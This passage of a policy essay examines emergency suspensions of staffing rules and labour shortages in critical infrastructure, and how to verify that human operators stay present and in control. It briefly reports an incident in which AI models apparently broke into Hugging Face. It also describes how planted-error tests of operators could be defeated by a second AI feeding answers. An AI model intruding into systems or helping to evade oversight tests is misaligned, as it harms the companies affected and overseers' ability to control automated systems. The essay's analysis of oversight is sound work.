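In early 1915 the British army was short of shells, and ministers thought work rules in the engineering shops were holding up production. Craft unions reserved certain machines for apprenticed men, kept women and boys off skilled work, and restricted overtime. Most of these rules were customs or local agreements rather than statutes.

At a conference in the Treasury from 17 to 19 March, union leaders agreed to relax the rules and not to strike during the war. According to the TUC, the national federation of unions, the miners walked out on the first day. The engineers did not sign until ministers assured them that the change would apply only to war production and that the government would limit the firms' profits. The Treasury Agreement stated that any departure from the old practices "shall only be for the period of the War". In July the Munitions of War Act made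 the relaxation compulsory and required employers to record each departure.

In 1919 the labour minister, Sir Robert Horne, told the Commons that the government had records of 30,000 to 40,000 departures from customary work rules, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Most involved women working on machines previously reserved for men, or changes such as piece rates in place of hourly pay. When an MP asked why customs that had never been law now needed an act, Horne replied that only an act could compel employers to honour the government's pledge to restore them. J. R. Clynes, a Labour MP who had been at the Treasury conference, said the unions did not trust employers to do so voluntarily.

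The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act became law on 15 August 1919. It gave employers two months to restore each practice and made them keep it for a year, with a fine of £25 for each day of delay. A factory built during the war had to adopt the rules of the most similar pre-war factory. The act did not cover industries new to the country, as Horne confirmed during the bill's final stages (Hansard, 1919). A clause reprinted in *Labour supply and regulation* let an employer defend a breach by showing that the union had agreed to it.

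Most employers seem to have complied. *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (Rubin, 1989) cites a count of only 25 complaints on the Clyde, a centre of shipbuilding and engineering. It also cites the labour historian G. D. H. Cole's view that restoring the customs was the employers' "line of least resistance" after the unions' wartime campaign. The tribunals offered weaker protection. One fined a firm £50, the equivalent of two days' delay, and a Glasgow box maker accused of keeping women on won its case. When a Scottish appeal judge ruled against a union, the ministry's top civil servant privately conceded that the decision "certainly is not in harmony with the promises".

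The guarantee was also short, and for most firms it ran out in the autumn of 1920. A slump was just beginning, and unemployment passed 10% by March 1921 (Fraser, 1999, *The Industrial Relations of Depression, 1921–33*). In 1922 the engineering employers locked out the union for about three months in a dispute over who controlled overtime and the running of the shops, and the employers won. The skilled men had therefore recovered their old rules only long enough to bargain over them. Much of the harm from restoring the rules fell on women who lost jobs they had done throughout the war.

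### A date that never came

In the Second World War the unions gave up their practices again, and in February 1942 Parliament passed a second restoration act. Its written terms were more generous than the first act's. Employers would have to restore the old practices within two months of the end of the "war period" and keep them for 18 months, but the minister of labour had to decide when that period ended.

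In December 1946 the minister, George Isaacs, said he would appoint a day in December 1947 (Hansard (1946)). In October 1947 he put it off for twelve months to avoid disturbing production, and the government kept postponing it each year. An act of December 1950 removed the deadline. After that, the duty to restore would begin only if the minister recommended an order and both houses approved it. Lord Altrincham, speaking for the opposition, told the Lords that the bill's real purpose was "to validate the non-restoration of pre-war trade practices" (Hansard (1950)). The order appears never to have been made.

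The drafting made postponement easy, but the unions could have objected and chose not to. Jobs were plentiful, so the old defences against unemployment mattered less. Isaacs also told MPs that many of the less skilled workers who came in during the war had since joined the unions (Hansard, 1950). A union that demanded restoration would have been asking employers to displace its own members. Full restoration would also have disrupted many workplaces, because women's share of jobs in the metal and chemical industries had risen from 16% in 1939 to 37% in 1943 (Hart and Roberts, 2023, *Women Workers in Essential British Metal and Chemical Industries*).

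### Recent suspensions

Since 2020, governments have suspended several staffing and working-time rules, each time to get more work out of the people available. None of the suspensions allowed a machine to replace a worker.

| Rule suspended | Who could suspend it | When it was due to end | Did the rule return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's labour code, from March 2022 | Parliament, for as long as it keeps extending martial law | With martial law | Not yet |
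| US truck drivers' hours, March 2020 to October 2022 | The federal truck-safety agency | On a set date, repeatedly extended | Yes |
| US nuclear workers' hours, from spring 2020 | The nuclear regulator, plant by plant | After 60 days, renewable | Yes |
| Certificates for US and Canadian grid operators, from March 2020 | The grid reliability bodies | 31 December 2020 | Yes |

Ukraine's wartime labour law took effect on 24 March 2022. PwC's *The Law on organisation of labour relations under martial law* explains that it overrides other labour legislation while martial law lasts and lets employers suspend parts of collective agreements. It originally raised the maximum working week from 40 to 60 hours, and that limit now applies to workers in critical infrastructure. The law has no fixed end date because it depends on martial law, which the president proposes and parliament approves for a limited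 period, most recently 90 days. Martial law was first imposed for a few weeks but has lasted more than four and a half years. In October 2026 parliament extended it to 29 January 2027, in its 21st such vote, according to UNN's *Parliament supported the extension of martial law in Ukraine* (2026).

US rules normally allow truck drivers 11 hours of driving before a ten-hour break. On 13 March 2020 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration lifted the limit nationwide for drivers carrying emergency supplies such as food and medical equipment. It kept extending the waiver for 31 months, with changes to the list of goods.

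Staff in safety-critical jobs at nuclear plants may normally work at most 72 hours in any seven days. During the pandemic, a company short of healthy staff could apply for permission to raise that limit to 86 hours for 60 days, with at least ten hours off between shifts. The number of licensed operators required in the control room stayed the same. NERC and the federal energy regulator told grid companies they would accept the pandemic as a valid reason for having to use operators without a current certificate, provided the companies reported it. New York's grid operator avoided relying on substitutes by having some of its control-room staff live on site for weeks.

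None of these bodies appears to have published a comparison of accidents or errors with and without the relaxed rule. Deaths in crashes involving large American trucks rose by about 17% in 2021, but so did road deaths in general, though not necessarily by the same amount, and the crash statistics do not identify which trucks were using the waiver. The agency began asking firms for monthly reports on their use of the waiver only in the second year. Ukraine suspended most workplace inspections in March 2022, which removed one of the main ways to find out whether relaxed rules were causing harm. An industry that wanted a rule repealed could therefore point to years without an obvious disaster, and nobody would have the data to test its argument.

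### Higgs and the ratchet

Economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments expand in a crisis and afterwards give up only some of their new powers. In his account, each crisis leaves the state larger and its powers wider than they would otherwise have been. Agencies and firms that benefit from a measure lobby to keep it, court rulings made under pressure become precedents, and the public gets used to measures that once seemed exceptional. The United States began withholding income tax from most wages in 1943 to pay for the war, and still does. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks under a 1917 law passed for use against enemies.

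Higgs explained how governments gain power over firms, whereas suspending a human-operation mandate frees firms from a rule. His mechanism could still apply, because firms that benefited from a suspension would lobby to extend it, and the public might get used to unstaffed plants.

The cases support him only in part. Truckers went back to their old driving limits, and nuclear staff to their old work limits. In 2023 the truck agency shortened the automatic waiver that follows a governor's declaration of a regional emergency, from 30 days to 14. Britain in 1919 is a clear counterexample, at least for a year or so. Britain in the 1940s fits his pattern, except that the people whose rights Parliament had suspended agreed to leave them suspended.

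Ukraine is a better example, though its emergency isn't over. openDemocracy's *Why is Ukraine stripping back workers' rights?* reported on a further law of August 2022 that let firms with up to 250 employees replace the labour code with individual contracts. Under union pressure, legislators limited it at the last minute to the period of martial law. The government had first tried to pass it in 2021, before the full-scale invasion. Another law from that summer legalised zero-hours contracts, and it will outlast martial law. The unions complained that they couldn't call strikes or protests against these changes because martial law banned both.

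This suggests adding to Higgs's account that some changes that outlast an emergency were planned before it. The emergency makes them easier to pass because opponents can't organise. In the United States, permanently looser break rules for truckers took effect in September 2020, but the agency had proposed them the previous year. A suspended rule can also disappear before the emergency ends. According to UNN's *Cabinet of Ministers approved the draft of the new Labor Code*, Ukraine's cabinet approved a draft in January 2026 to replace the 1971 labour code. If the draft becomes law before martial law ends, the old code will not return afterwards.

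### When the operators have left

Limits on truck drivers' hours were easy to restore because the drivers were still driving. The regulator set an expiry date for the suspension, after which they went back to shorter hours. Britain's skilled engineers had also stayed in or near their trade, and many had worked beside the people they were later able to replace. If a government suspended a human-operation mandate so that software could run a control room alone, the operators would leave and some would never return.

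Suppose a utility dismisses 100 operators on the first day of a suspension, and half of those still available each year retire, move away or take other work. The number it could recall depends heavily on how long the suspension lasts:

| Length of suspension | Operators still available |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 84 |
| 31 months, as for American truckers | 17 |
| 4 years and 8 months, as in Ukraine so far | 4 |

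The rate of loss is a guess, and the table doesn't account for the skills that returning operators would have lost. If the training college trained 20 new operators a year, a utility left with 17 would need more than four years to fill its posts, and ordinary staff shortages would make that longer. During those years the regulator could either shut down the plant or extend the suspension, and it would almost certainly extend it.

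Equipment is another obstacle. A company that expects the suspension to continue will remove manual controls as they wear out and build new plants without control rooms. The 1919 act partly addressed this by covering factories that had started during the war. But it excluded new industries, which would be a large gap today because the owner of a fully automated chip plant or robot factory would have a good argument that nothing like it existed before the emergency.

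War also creates the strongest case for suspending the rules, because the army wants the people who operate the infrastructure. A government could protect these operators from conscription instead. In Ukraine, companies that the government classes as critical can already protect some of their staff from mobilisation.

### Emergency powers against automation

Emergency powers can also take control away from machines. In July 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited an incident that month in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

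California's Department of Motor Vehicles used a power of this kind on a smaller scale in October 2023. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect after one of the company's driverless taxis in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. The order was easy to obey because a city doesn't depend on one company's robotaxis and almost anyone with a licence can drive.

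An order to switch off the software running a power grid would work only if people were ready to take over. If only the software could balance supply and demand, the order would cause a blackout, and the software's operator would say so. A human-operation mandate keeps trained people at the controls, which makes the order credible. Suspending the mandate therefore weakens the government's power to shut down a dangerous system, possibly during the crisis in which it most needs that power.

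### Clauses that would limit a suspension

Judging by the two British acts, the most important clause is one that restores the rule automatically on a date fixed in advance and requires a vote for any longer suspension. In 1919 the employer's duty began automatically two months after the act passed. By 1950 the suspension continued unless a minister decided to restore the rule and Parliament approved.

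Regular votes alone do not keep suspensions short, as Ukraine's 21 extensions show, though few people would call the war a pretext. Under South Africa's constitution, a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency the first time, for up to three months, but each later extension needs 60%. Ukraine's latest extension received 293 votes, or 65% of the seats in its parliament, so an extension during a genuine war could meet that threshold, while a staffing waiver that mainly benefited a few utilities might not.

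The law should also tell the regulator to relax the rules on working hours, certificates and retirement ages before the rule requiring a human operator. American regulators did this in the pandemic. If a post has to go unstaffed, the company should keep the operator on its payroll and leave the manual controls in place. For 100 operators at $100,000 each, that would cost $10 million a year, which the government could reasonably pay, since it ordered the suspension. The operators would also have to run the plant by hand at regular intervals to keep their skills.

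Any plant that opens during the suspension should have to meet the rule once the suspension ends, with no exception for new industries, and its owner should know this before building it. From the first day, companies should report every shift they run without the required person, along with every error and accident. The regulator could then compare the safety of those shifts with that of staffed sites, using records instead of memory.

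I would drop the defence that let a British employer escape liability by reaching an agreement with the union. The unions themselves had given up those practices, so they were entitled to waive their return. A human-operation mandate is meant to protect the whole public, and a union that had accepted good severance pay for its members would have no right to waive that protection for everyone else.

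## Labour shortage and ageing populations

A utility may want to obey a human-operation mandate but be unable to find enough qualified people. It then has to leave a post empty and break the mandate, shut the site, or ask for an exception. If many companies ask at once, the regulator will find it hard to refuse.

### How many people one post takes

Staffing one post around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,750 hours a year after weekends, holidays and sick leave, so the earlier examples assumed five people per post. A country with 10,000 such posts needs 50,000 operators. If 5% of them leave each year, 2,500 newly qualified people must replace them, and if a third of trainees fail, 3,750 must start training each year. With a three-year course, around 10,000 people would be in training at any time.

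Work that demands close attention takes more people. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the US Federal Aviation Administration multiplies the number of controllers it needs on duty by 1.87 to allow for leave, training and other absences. That gives 5.6 controllers for a position open around the clock in three eight-hour shifts. But controllers direct traffic for only about four hours of each shift and spend the rest on breaks, on other duties or waiting for a position.

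| Hours directing traffic per eight-hour shift | Controllers needed for one position open day and night |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 11.2 |

Many positions close or merge at night, so actual staffing totals are lower. Still, a legislature that budgeted five people per post for this kind of work could end up with half the staff it needed.

### Japan's freight shortage

In April 2024, Japan capped truck drivers' overtime at 960 hours a year, having previously set no effective limit (Hiyama, 2024, *New rules drive struggling trucking sector to the edge*). The cap puts the same pressure on staffing as a rule requiring human drivers would, though it does not itself require them. Drivers of large trucks worked an average of 2,484 hours in 2024, against 2,052 for all Japanese workers. If their hours matched that national average, the industry would need 21% more drivers to do the same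 work.

The number of truck drivers in Japan peaked at 980,000 in 1995 and may drop to about 520,000 by 2030, according to the World Economic Forum's *How an automated highway could help Japan's logistics industry* (2024). Before the overtime cap took effect, the government estimated that, without countermeasures, Japan would lack 14% of the freight capacity it needed in 2024 and 34% in 2030. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that drivers who relied on overtime pay were talking of quitting.

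The serious freight stoppage feared in 2024 did not happen, as the prime minister told colleagues in March 2025, according to the transport ministry's account of its policies, MLIT's *国土交通省の物流政策の概要について* (2026). The government's logistics plan for 2026 to 2030, MLIT's *総合物流施策大綱（2026年度～2030年度）* (2026), credits fuller trucks, fewer repeat deliveries and a shift to other modes of transport for largely closing the 14% gap, though some carriers restricted service. Trucks used 37.7% of their carrying capacity in 2019 and 41.3% in 2024, which alone lets the same trucks carry nearly 10% more over the same distance.

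Officials have also lowered their shortfall forecast for 2030. The Cabinet Secretariat's *総合物流施策大綱（2026年度～2030年度）の案について* gives figures of 7% under average assumptions, 15% if freight stays at its 2024 volume and 25% if it returns to its 2019 volume. Planned measures would add capacity worth 25.7 percentage points. More than half, 14.1 points, would come from shorter waits at warehouses and fuller trucks, which make better use of drivers without replacing them. Automated trucks, rail, ships, aircraft and double-length trucks would together add another 6.4 points.

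The government is nevertheless backing automation heavily. Since March 2025 companies have tested automated trucks on about 100 km of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, which has a priority lane for automated vehicles late at night. The government wants "Level 4" trucks, which need no human driver under set conditions, on expressways as soon as possible from 2026, with one person monitoring several remotely. It also wants autonomous ships in full commercial service by about 2030. For the 2027 budget, the ministry's logistics bureau requested ¥20.9 billion for freight reform, 2.15 times the previous sum, including more for automated driving (Kaiji Press' *物流で倍増超、新大綱の取り組み加速* (2026)).

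The target for 2030 is 1,000 automated trucks. If each ran 20 hours a day, it would do the work of about three drivers, so the trucks would replace about 3,000 people, less than 1% of the expected workforce. For now the policy matters mainly because it commits the state to removing the driver. The ministry has estimated that if the number of commercial drivers fell by 200,000 by 2050 and automation kept the business at its present size, companies would have about ¥1 trillion a year in former wages to invest.

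### Ships' officers and air traffic controllers

Employers can fill a licensed post only with someone who holds the licence. BIMCO and ICS's *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026) estimates that the world's merchant ships are short of 39,100 officers, or 3.6% of the number they need, up from 26,240 in 2021. Both publishers represent shipowners, who benefit when governments train more officers.

BIMCO (2021) forecast that the world merchant fleet would need 89,510 more officers by 2026. Demand rose by about 204,000, so the shortage widened even though supply grew by about 191,000. Training also expanded, from one cadet for every 4.8 officers in 2021 to one for every 3.8 now, which implies that the number of cadets rose from about 179,000 to 276,000. BIMCO (2026) forecasts that the fleet will need another 113,735 officers by 2030. That is growth of about 2% a year, half the recent rate, but the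 2021 forecast was far too low.

Shipowners can recruit from almost anywhere, and the Philippines, India, China, Russia and Indonesia supply more than half of the world's seafarers. Nearly four in five junior officers are 40 or younger. A country that required its own residents to operate its power grid would have no comparable pool of workers to recruit from.

American air traffic control is short of staff for a different reason. Between 2013 and 2023 the FAA hired only two thirds of the controllers it needed according to its own models, partly because government shutdowns and the pandemic interrupted hiring and training (National Academies, *Actions from Federal Government Needed to Alleviate Air Traffic Controller Staffing Shortages*, 2025). Full certification at the most demanding sites can take up to four years, so staffing recovers much later than hiring. In 2024 the agency hired 1,811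 people but gained only 108 controllers who were certified or recertifying at a new site (FAA).

The FAA now plans to hire 6,900 people between 2026 and 2028 but expects to lose 5,307, many of them trainees who fail or leave. It projects only 618 more fully certified controllers by the end of 2028, or one for every 11 recruits. That would leave it about 1,250 short of its target, although trainees do some of the work before they finish training.

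### What regulators did about empty posts

Emergency waivers suit temporary shortages. The FAA's controller shortage persisted, so the agency turned to mandatory overtime, which cost $53 million in 2013 and $259 million in 2025. Controllers averaged 167 hours of overtime each in 2024, according to *FAA air traffic overtime costs soar as hiring lags, report says* (Shepardson, 2025). The agency admits that this far exceeds reasonable use and that chronic overtime tires controllers and drives some to leave, so relying on it risks worsening the shortage.

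In May 2026 the FAA also cut its target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563, according to AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Plan* (2026). Nearly nine tenths of the cut came from lowering the allowance for absences from 2.14 to 1.87. About 11,000 certified controllers were at work, so the lower target alone reduced the shortage from roughly 3,600 to 1,600.

The FAA's new staffing target for air traffic controllers may be right. The National Academies judged the agency's traditional modelling sound, but could not determine how accurate either that approach or its rival was. The controllers' union, NATCA (2025), blames the traditional modelling for the shortage, which it put at about 3,800 controllers. According to FLYING, the union had no say in the new target. The union gains from a high target and the agency from a low one. If a law required only "adequate"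 staff, regulators could settle that dispute by changing a formula, so the law should state which posts a company must fill.

Japan is raising the number of machines each worker handles. Besides remote monitoring of trucks, officials are considering whether one pilot could fly five or more delivery drones at once. Japan is also recruiting abroad, but under one type of skilled-worker visa it will admit at most 22,100 foreign workers to drive trucks, buses and taxis by the end of fiscal 2028. A subsidiary of the delivery group Yamato has begun training foreign drivers although it does not yet have a driver shortage, according to Asia News Network's *Crisis in Japan as country relies on foreign workers to secure transportation*.

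A regulator that is short of staff can also keep the rule requiring humans and reduce the service. In November 2025, when controllers were working unpaid during a government shutdown, the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports. It had no software that could do the controllers' work, so it had to limit traffic to what they could handle. If such software had been available, passengers would have asked why the FAA was not using it.

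### Repeal or better pay

These shortages may make it popular to repeal staffing rules. People see such a rule as protecting workers when jobs are scarce, but it looks like an obstacle when nobody applies, as it came to look to New Jersey's filling-station owners. In March 2026 the Japan Foreign Trade Council (2026), which represents trading companies, asked the government to automate port terminals further because of a shortage of dockworkers, warning that Japan's ports might otherwise stop functioning properly.

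Unions also have less reason to resist automation when it fills vacancies instead of replacing members. A senior official of Japan's council of transport unions sat on the expert panel behind the logistics plan, according to the Digital Agency (2026). His membership doesn't prove that the unions endorsed driverless trucks, but it contrasts sharply with the American dockworkers' strike.

Another explanation is that employers are short of people because they offer poor pay or too few training places. Japanese drivers of large trucks earned ¥4.92 million in 2024, against an average of ¥5.27 million for all workers. They also worked about a fifth longer, so they earned 23% less per hour. Their pay had risen 8% since 2020, but the share of trucking workers under 30 fell from 10.3% to 10.1%. A pay rise evidently attracts few young people if the job still pays less than the alternatives.

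Bringing 520,000 drivers up to average annual pay would cost between ¥180 billion and ¥470 billion a year, depending on how many drive smaller trucks, whose drivers earn less. That is many times the ministry's budget request but under 0.1% of Japan's economy. Higher pay can move workers between jobs more easily than it can enlarge a shrinking workforce, so the extra drivers would probably come from other industries, and care homes and building firms are short of staff too.

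The American evidence on pay is mixed. The FAA raised starting pay at its academy by nearly 30% in 2025 and hired 2,028 trainees, the most since 2008. It also streamlined recruitment that year, so the raise may not fully explain the hiring, and it now calls training capacity the main limit on growth. A bonus for air traffic controllers who postponed retirement went to almost 400 people and cost about $12.3 million. Only 24% of controllers retire in their first year of eligibility, so many recipients would probably have stayed anyway. If a quarter of them would otherwise have retired, the bonus kept about 100 people at about $123,000 each. Retirements that year were still slightly higher than the agency had projected.

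Ships' officers are better evidence that supply can grow quickly when training places do, although the workforce report does not separate the effect of pay. None of these cases shows whether a mandate would itself attract recruits. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that young people avoid careers they expect machines to take. If so, a law guaranteeing the post for 20 years might attract them by removing that fear. Japan's ministry seems to recognise the problem, and plans to present logistics as a career with a future by publicising the tasks that will still need people as AI advances, including remote monitoring. Recruits would have little assurance, however, if legislators reopened the law at every shortage.

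On balance, the evidence suggests that a government could fill a limited number of posts if it paid for training several years before the mandate took effect, but staffing every truck would be much harder.

### Ageing states and a common rule

Japan's working-age population will fall by about 18 million, or 24%, between 2025 and 2050. On UN projections, China's will shrink by a similar proportion and South Korea's by about a third, while America's stays roughly level, depending on immigration. A country losing workers gains more from automation than one that isn't, so it has more reason to reject a rule that binds both equally to keep humans in critical infrastructure.

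In the game set out earlier, a government that expected harm *d* from full automation complied only if its confidence in its rival exceeded 1/*d*. If a labour shortage adds a gain of *a* whenever that government automates, the threshold rises to (1 + *a*)/*d*. At *d* = 2, a gain of *a* = 0.5 raises it from 50% to 75%, and at *a* = 1 no level of confidence is enough. A rival that knows this also has less reason to comply.

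Japan's logistics plan justifies driverless trucks by the shortage of workers, but it also notes that the United States and China already run them commercially and calls for Japan to sell its own abroad. Countries that export labour have the opposite interest. The Philippines supplies about 203,000 ships' officers, whose jobs depend on ships continuing to need crews.

An ageing country would lose much less from a rule that required humans only at chokepoints than from a broader one. Japan could automate its trucks and still staff 10,000 critical posts with 50,000 people, fewer than one in 1,000 of its projected working-age population in 2050.

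## Verifying that people are present and in control

A country that has trained 50,000 operators and put them on the rota still has to show that they are doing the job. An inspector or a rival government would want to know whether the person at each post is present, competent, and in control of the outcome. Presence is the easiest of these to check and control is the hardest. Control matters most at posts where the person only approves what software proposes.

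| Question | Available evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is a person there? | Payroll, badge records, surprise visits | Whether the person is awake or doing anything |
| Is the person competent? | Licence examinations, drills run by hand | How the person performs on an ordinary night, or in a fault nobody has rehearsed |
| Does the person control the outcome? | Control-system logs, planted errors | Whether the software could act without the person |

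### Payroll records in nursing homes

American nursing homes used to report their own staffing, and only for a short period around their annual inspection. The federal government now collects daily payroll data year-round, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt examined the payroll records of 15,399 homes for the year from April 2017. They found that 70% of homes had reported more direct-care staff than their payrolls showed, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. The gap was widest at for-profit homes, and staffing dropped sharply on weekends.

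Some of those homes may have brought in extra staff for the inspection and reported truthfully. Either way, the inspector got a false picture of staffing during the rest of the year. A payroll is harder to falsify than a form because each entry should match a tax record and a worker's bank account, but it shows only that the company paid somebody.

Annual averages can also mislead, as Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2022) warned in a study of daily staffing at 13,339 nursing homes. A control room with two operators on weekdays and none at weekends averages 1.4 operators, which exceeds a legal minimum of one even though the room is empty two days a week. Inspectors therefore need staffing figures for each shift.

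The data was good, but the rule that would have relied on it did not last. In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, set a national minimum for nursing home staffing. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours of nursing a day, at least 55 of them from registered nurses, and a registered nurse on site at all times.

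Two federal district courts struck down the main requirements in 2025, one holding that the health department had exceeded its authority. That July, Congress barred enforcement until 30 September 2034. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) then removed the requirements from 2 February 2026, citing nurse shortages and the risk that rural and tribal homes would close. Federal rules again require a registered nurse for only eight consecutive hours a day, and allow waivers of that requirement. The government never enforced the 2024 minimum, so nobody knows how many homes would have met it or tried to cheat.

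### What surprise visits can find

If a data hall leaves 20% of its shifts without the required technician, an inspector who arrives at a random time has an 80% chance of finding the post filled. Over ten independent visits, the inspector has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of finding it filled every time, and so about an 89% chance of finding at least one empty shift.

| Share of shifts unstaffed | Chance that ten visits find at least one | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
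|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

Inspectors can spread their visits across a company's sites. If a company leaves a fifth of shifts empty at all 40 of its data halls, ten visits spread among them have the same 89% chance of finding an empty shift. This makes inspection affordable. Ten visits a year to each of 10,000 posts would take 500 inspectors making 200 visits each, whereas ten visits to each of 300 companies would take only 15. At an 89% chance of detection, a fine of about $11 million would deter a company from saving $10 million in wages by leaving shifts empty.

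These figures assume that companies can't predict visits. If a company empties its post only at night and inspectors come only in office hours, they will never find it empty. If the company learns about half the visits in time to fill the post, the chance of finding it empty at least once in ten visits falls from 89% to 65%. A single empty shift might be due to illness, and the chance of finding two or more in ten visits is only 62%, even if the company predicts none of them.

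If a nominal operator is always present, an inspector will never find the post empty, however many visits they make.

### Rest-hour records at sea

Seafarers must record their hours of work and rest so that inspectors can check whether they are too tired to work safely. *A Culture of Adjustment*, a World Maritime University study by Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, drew on interviews with 81 seafarers, inspectors and industry representatives and concluded that false records were widespread. Port inspectors systematically checked the watch schedule and the rest records, but said they rarely tested whether the records were accurate.

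*Quantifying an Inconvenient Truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey from the same university. Of the seafarers who answered a question about adjusting their records after exceeding the limits, 64.3% said they sometimes did so and 31.6% said they never did. Most of the rest said that someone else, such as a superior, adjusted the records for them. The most common reason, which 80.2% agreed with, was to avoid findings during an inspection. The respondents were volunteers, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. However, an earlier survey of British seafarers found that a similar proportion, 37.3%, never under-recorded their hours.

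Software did not stop ships from adjusting their records of working hours. Among seafarers who used it to log their hours, 93.6% said it alerted them when they broke a limit, but the alerts also show crews which entries to change. About half of respondents said that when they reported a breach, the company told the ship to adjust the record, while only 22.4% said it sent more crew.

Ship crews have also lied about watches and rest. After the cargo ship Priscilla ran aground, British investigators found that the crew had falsified records to convince auditors that an extra lookout had been on duty at night. An inspection of another ship, the Danio, found false rest records in 2009, and investigators found false records again after the ship ran aground.

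Baumler and colleagues recommend comparing records and interviewing crew in confidence. For example, a rest log might list a seafarer as asleep at an hour when the cargo log lists the same person as supervising a crane. Such checks work best when different people keep the records for different reasons. A utility that kept its own staff roster, badge log and shift report could make all three match.

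### Peach Bottom

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the required operators were usually in the control room, but some slept on duty. The NRC received a report of this on 24 March 1987 and a week later ordered the plant's running reactor to shut down. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) stated that operators and supervisors had slept or been inattentive at times for at least five months, particularly on the night shift, and that managers either knew or should have known.

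A shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators were once dozing at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) also told the NRC's commissioners that operators had played video games on duty and at times left the control room unattended.

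*Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the NRC acted on a tip even though it had an inspectors' office at the plant. The NRC then sent pairs of inspectors to watch the control room around the clock, and a reactor operator reportedly had to wake one of them twice. NRC investigators obtained the plant's badge log, which recorded the minute at which each inspector entered and left, including 27 minutes when neither was in the room. The log could not show whether the inspector was awake, so the investigators had to rely on witnesses. The witnesses had seen his head nod, but the investigators did not substantiate the claim that he had slept.

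Something similar happened twenty years later with the plant's security guards. According to POGO, a group that monitors the US government, a former security manager reported sleeping guards in March 2007. The NRC's regional office decided this was not an immediate safety issue. Its inspectors at the plant began investigating in September, after a television station said it had video. The agency's chairman said "the NRC missed it and the plant missed it," according to Daily Record/Sunday News' *Agency missed sleeping guards* (2008).

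Insiders provided the decisive evidence in both cases, and automation leaves fewer of them. A port with five crane operators instead of 100 has far fewer people who might report an abuse, and each may work alone. Requiring two people on each shift would provide a witness as well as a check, though it would double the wage bill. Two-person shifts would not be foolproof, since at Peach Bottom colleagues slept at the same time and supervisors tolerated it. A mandate should therefore also protect people who report breaches and let them report directly to the regulator.

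### Testing whether the operator can do the job

A licence shows that its holder could do the job when tested, but not whether they are alert on a given shift. The operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom were licensed. American reactor operators take a written exam and an operating test to qualify, then another operating test every year.

People also cheat in examinations. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of the officers who staff its nuclear launch centres had cheated on a proficiency test or known that others were cheating. Some had texted the answers to colleagues. Private firms cheat too, as the training organisations that falsified flight tests for Citation pilots did. A regulator can prevent some of this cheating by setting and supervising the examinations itself, but it then has to pay for examiners.

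An unannounced drill gives better evidence. The inspector arrives at a random time and asks whoever is on duty to run part of the plant by hand for an hour. A company can't keep one skilled crew just for inspections, because it doesn't know which shift the inspector will choose. If a fifth of shifts could not run the plant, ten drills would have the same 89% chance as before of finding at least one of them.

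Drills have limits too. Operators concentrate harder when an inspector is watching. A badly run drill on a live grid could cause a blackout, so the riskiest exercises would have to be done on a simulator. Inspectors would also have to attend in person, because interviewees told Baumler and colleagues that crews adjust records, including those of drills.

### Testing whether the operator is in control

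A control-system log can record what the software proposed, when the operator confirmed it and when the equipment moved. If an operator confirms 400 proposals in a shift, each within three seconds, and refuses none, an inspector can reasonably conclude that nobody is examining them. Once the company knows that inspectors check response times, it can train operators to wait 30 seconds. A low refusal rate is just as hard to interpret, because an attentive operator supervising excellent software would refuse almost nothing.

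Surprise visits cannot detect a nominal operator, but planted errors, which Ghanem proposed for measuring independence, can distinguish nominal operators from attentive ones. Suppose an examiner inserts ten dangerous proposals among the real ones over several weeks, and an operator passes by catching at least seven. Someone who catches 90% of errors will pass almost 99% of the time, while someone who catches 20% will pass less than once in 1,000 tests.

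The test depends on the operator working without help. A second AI system could catch the planted errors and tell the operator through an earpiece which proposals to refuse. The examiner would have to remove such help, and the company must not know which proposals are false. The examiner also needs a way to insert false commands into the system that runs the plant, and hackers would want to find it.

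An inspector can also test whether a refusal stops the machine by asking the operator to withhold confirmation and watching whether the line stays out of service. If it does, the software waited in that test, but it might have another mode in which it doesn't wait.

### Sealed records for weapons

Arms control faces the same problem. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered how to verify a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They called it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, because changing a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might take only a software switch. They proposed proving afterwards that a person had ordered each attack:

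1. When an operator orders an attack, the state saves a record of it. This could include the data on the screen, video of the operator's hands on the controls, the command itself, and codes from physical keys held by the operator and the commander.
2. A tamper-resistant device on the console computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file gives a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to inspection.
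3. The console's box sends the hash and the time to a second box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
4. International inspectors visit periodically to check the boxes and collect the hashes. The state keeps the records.

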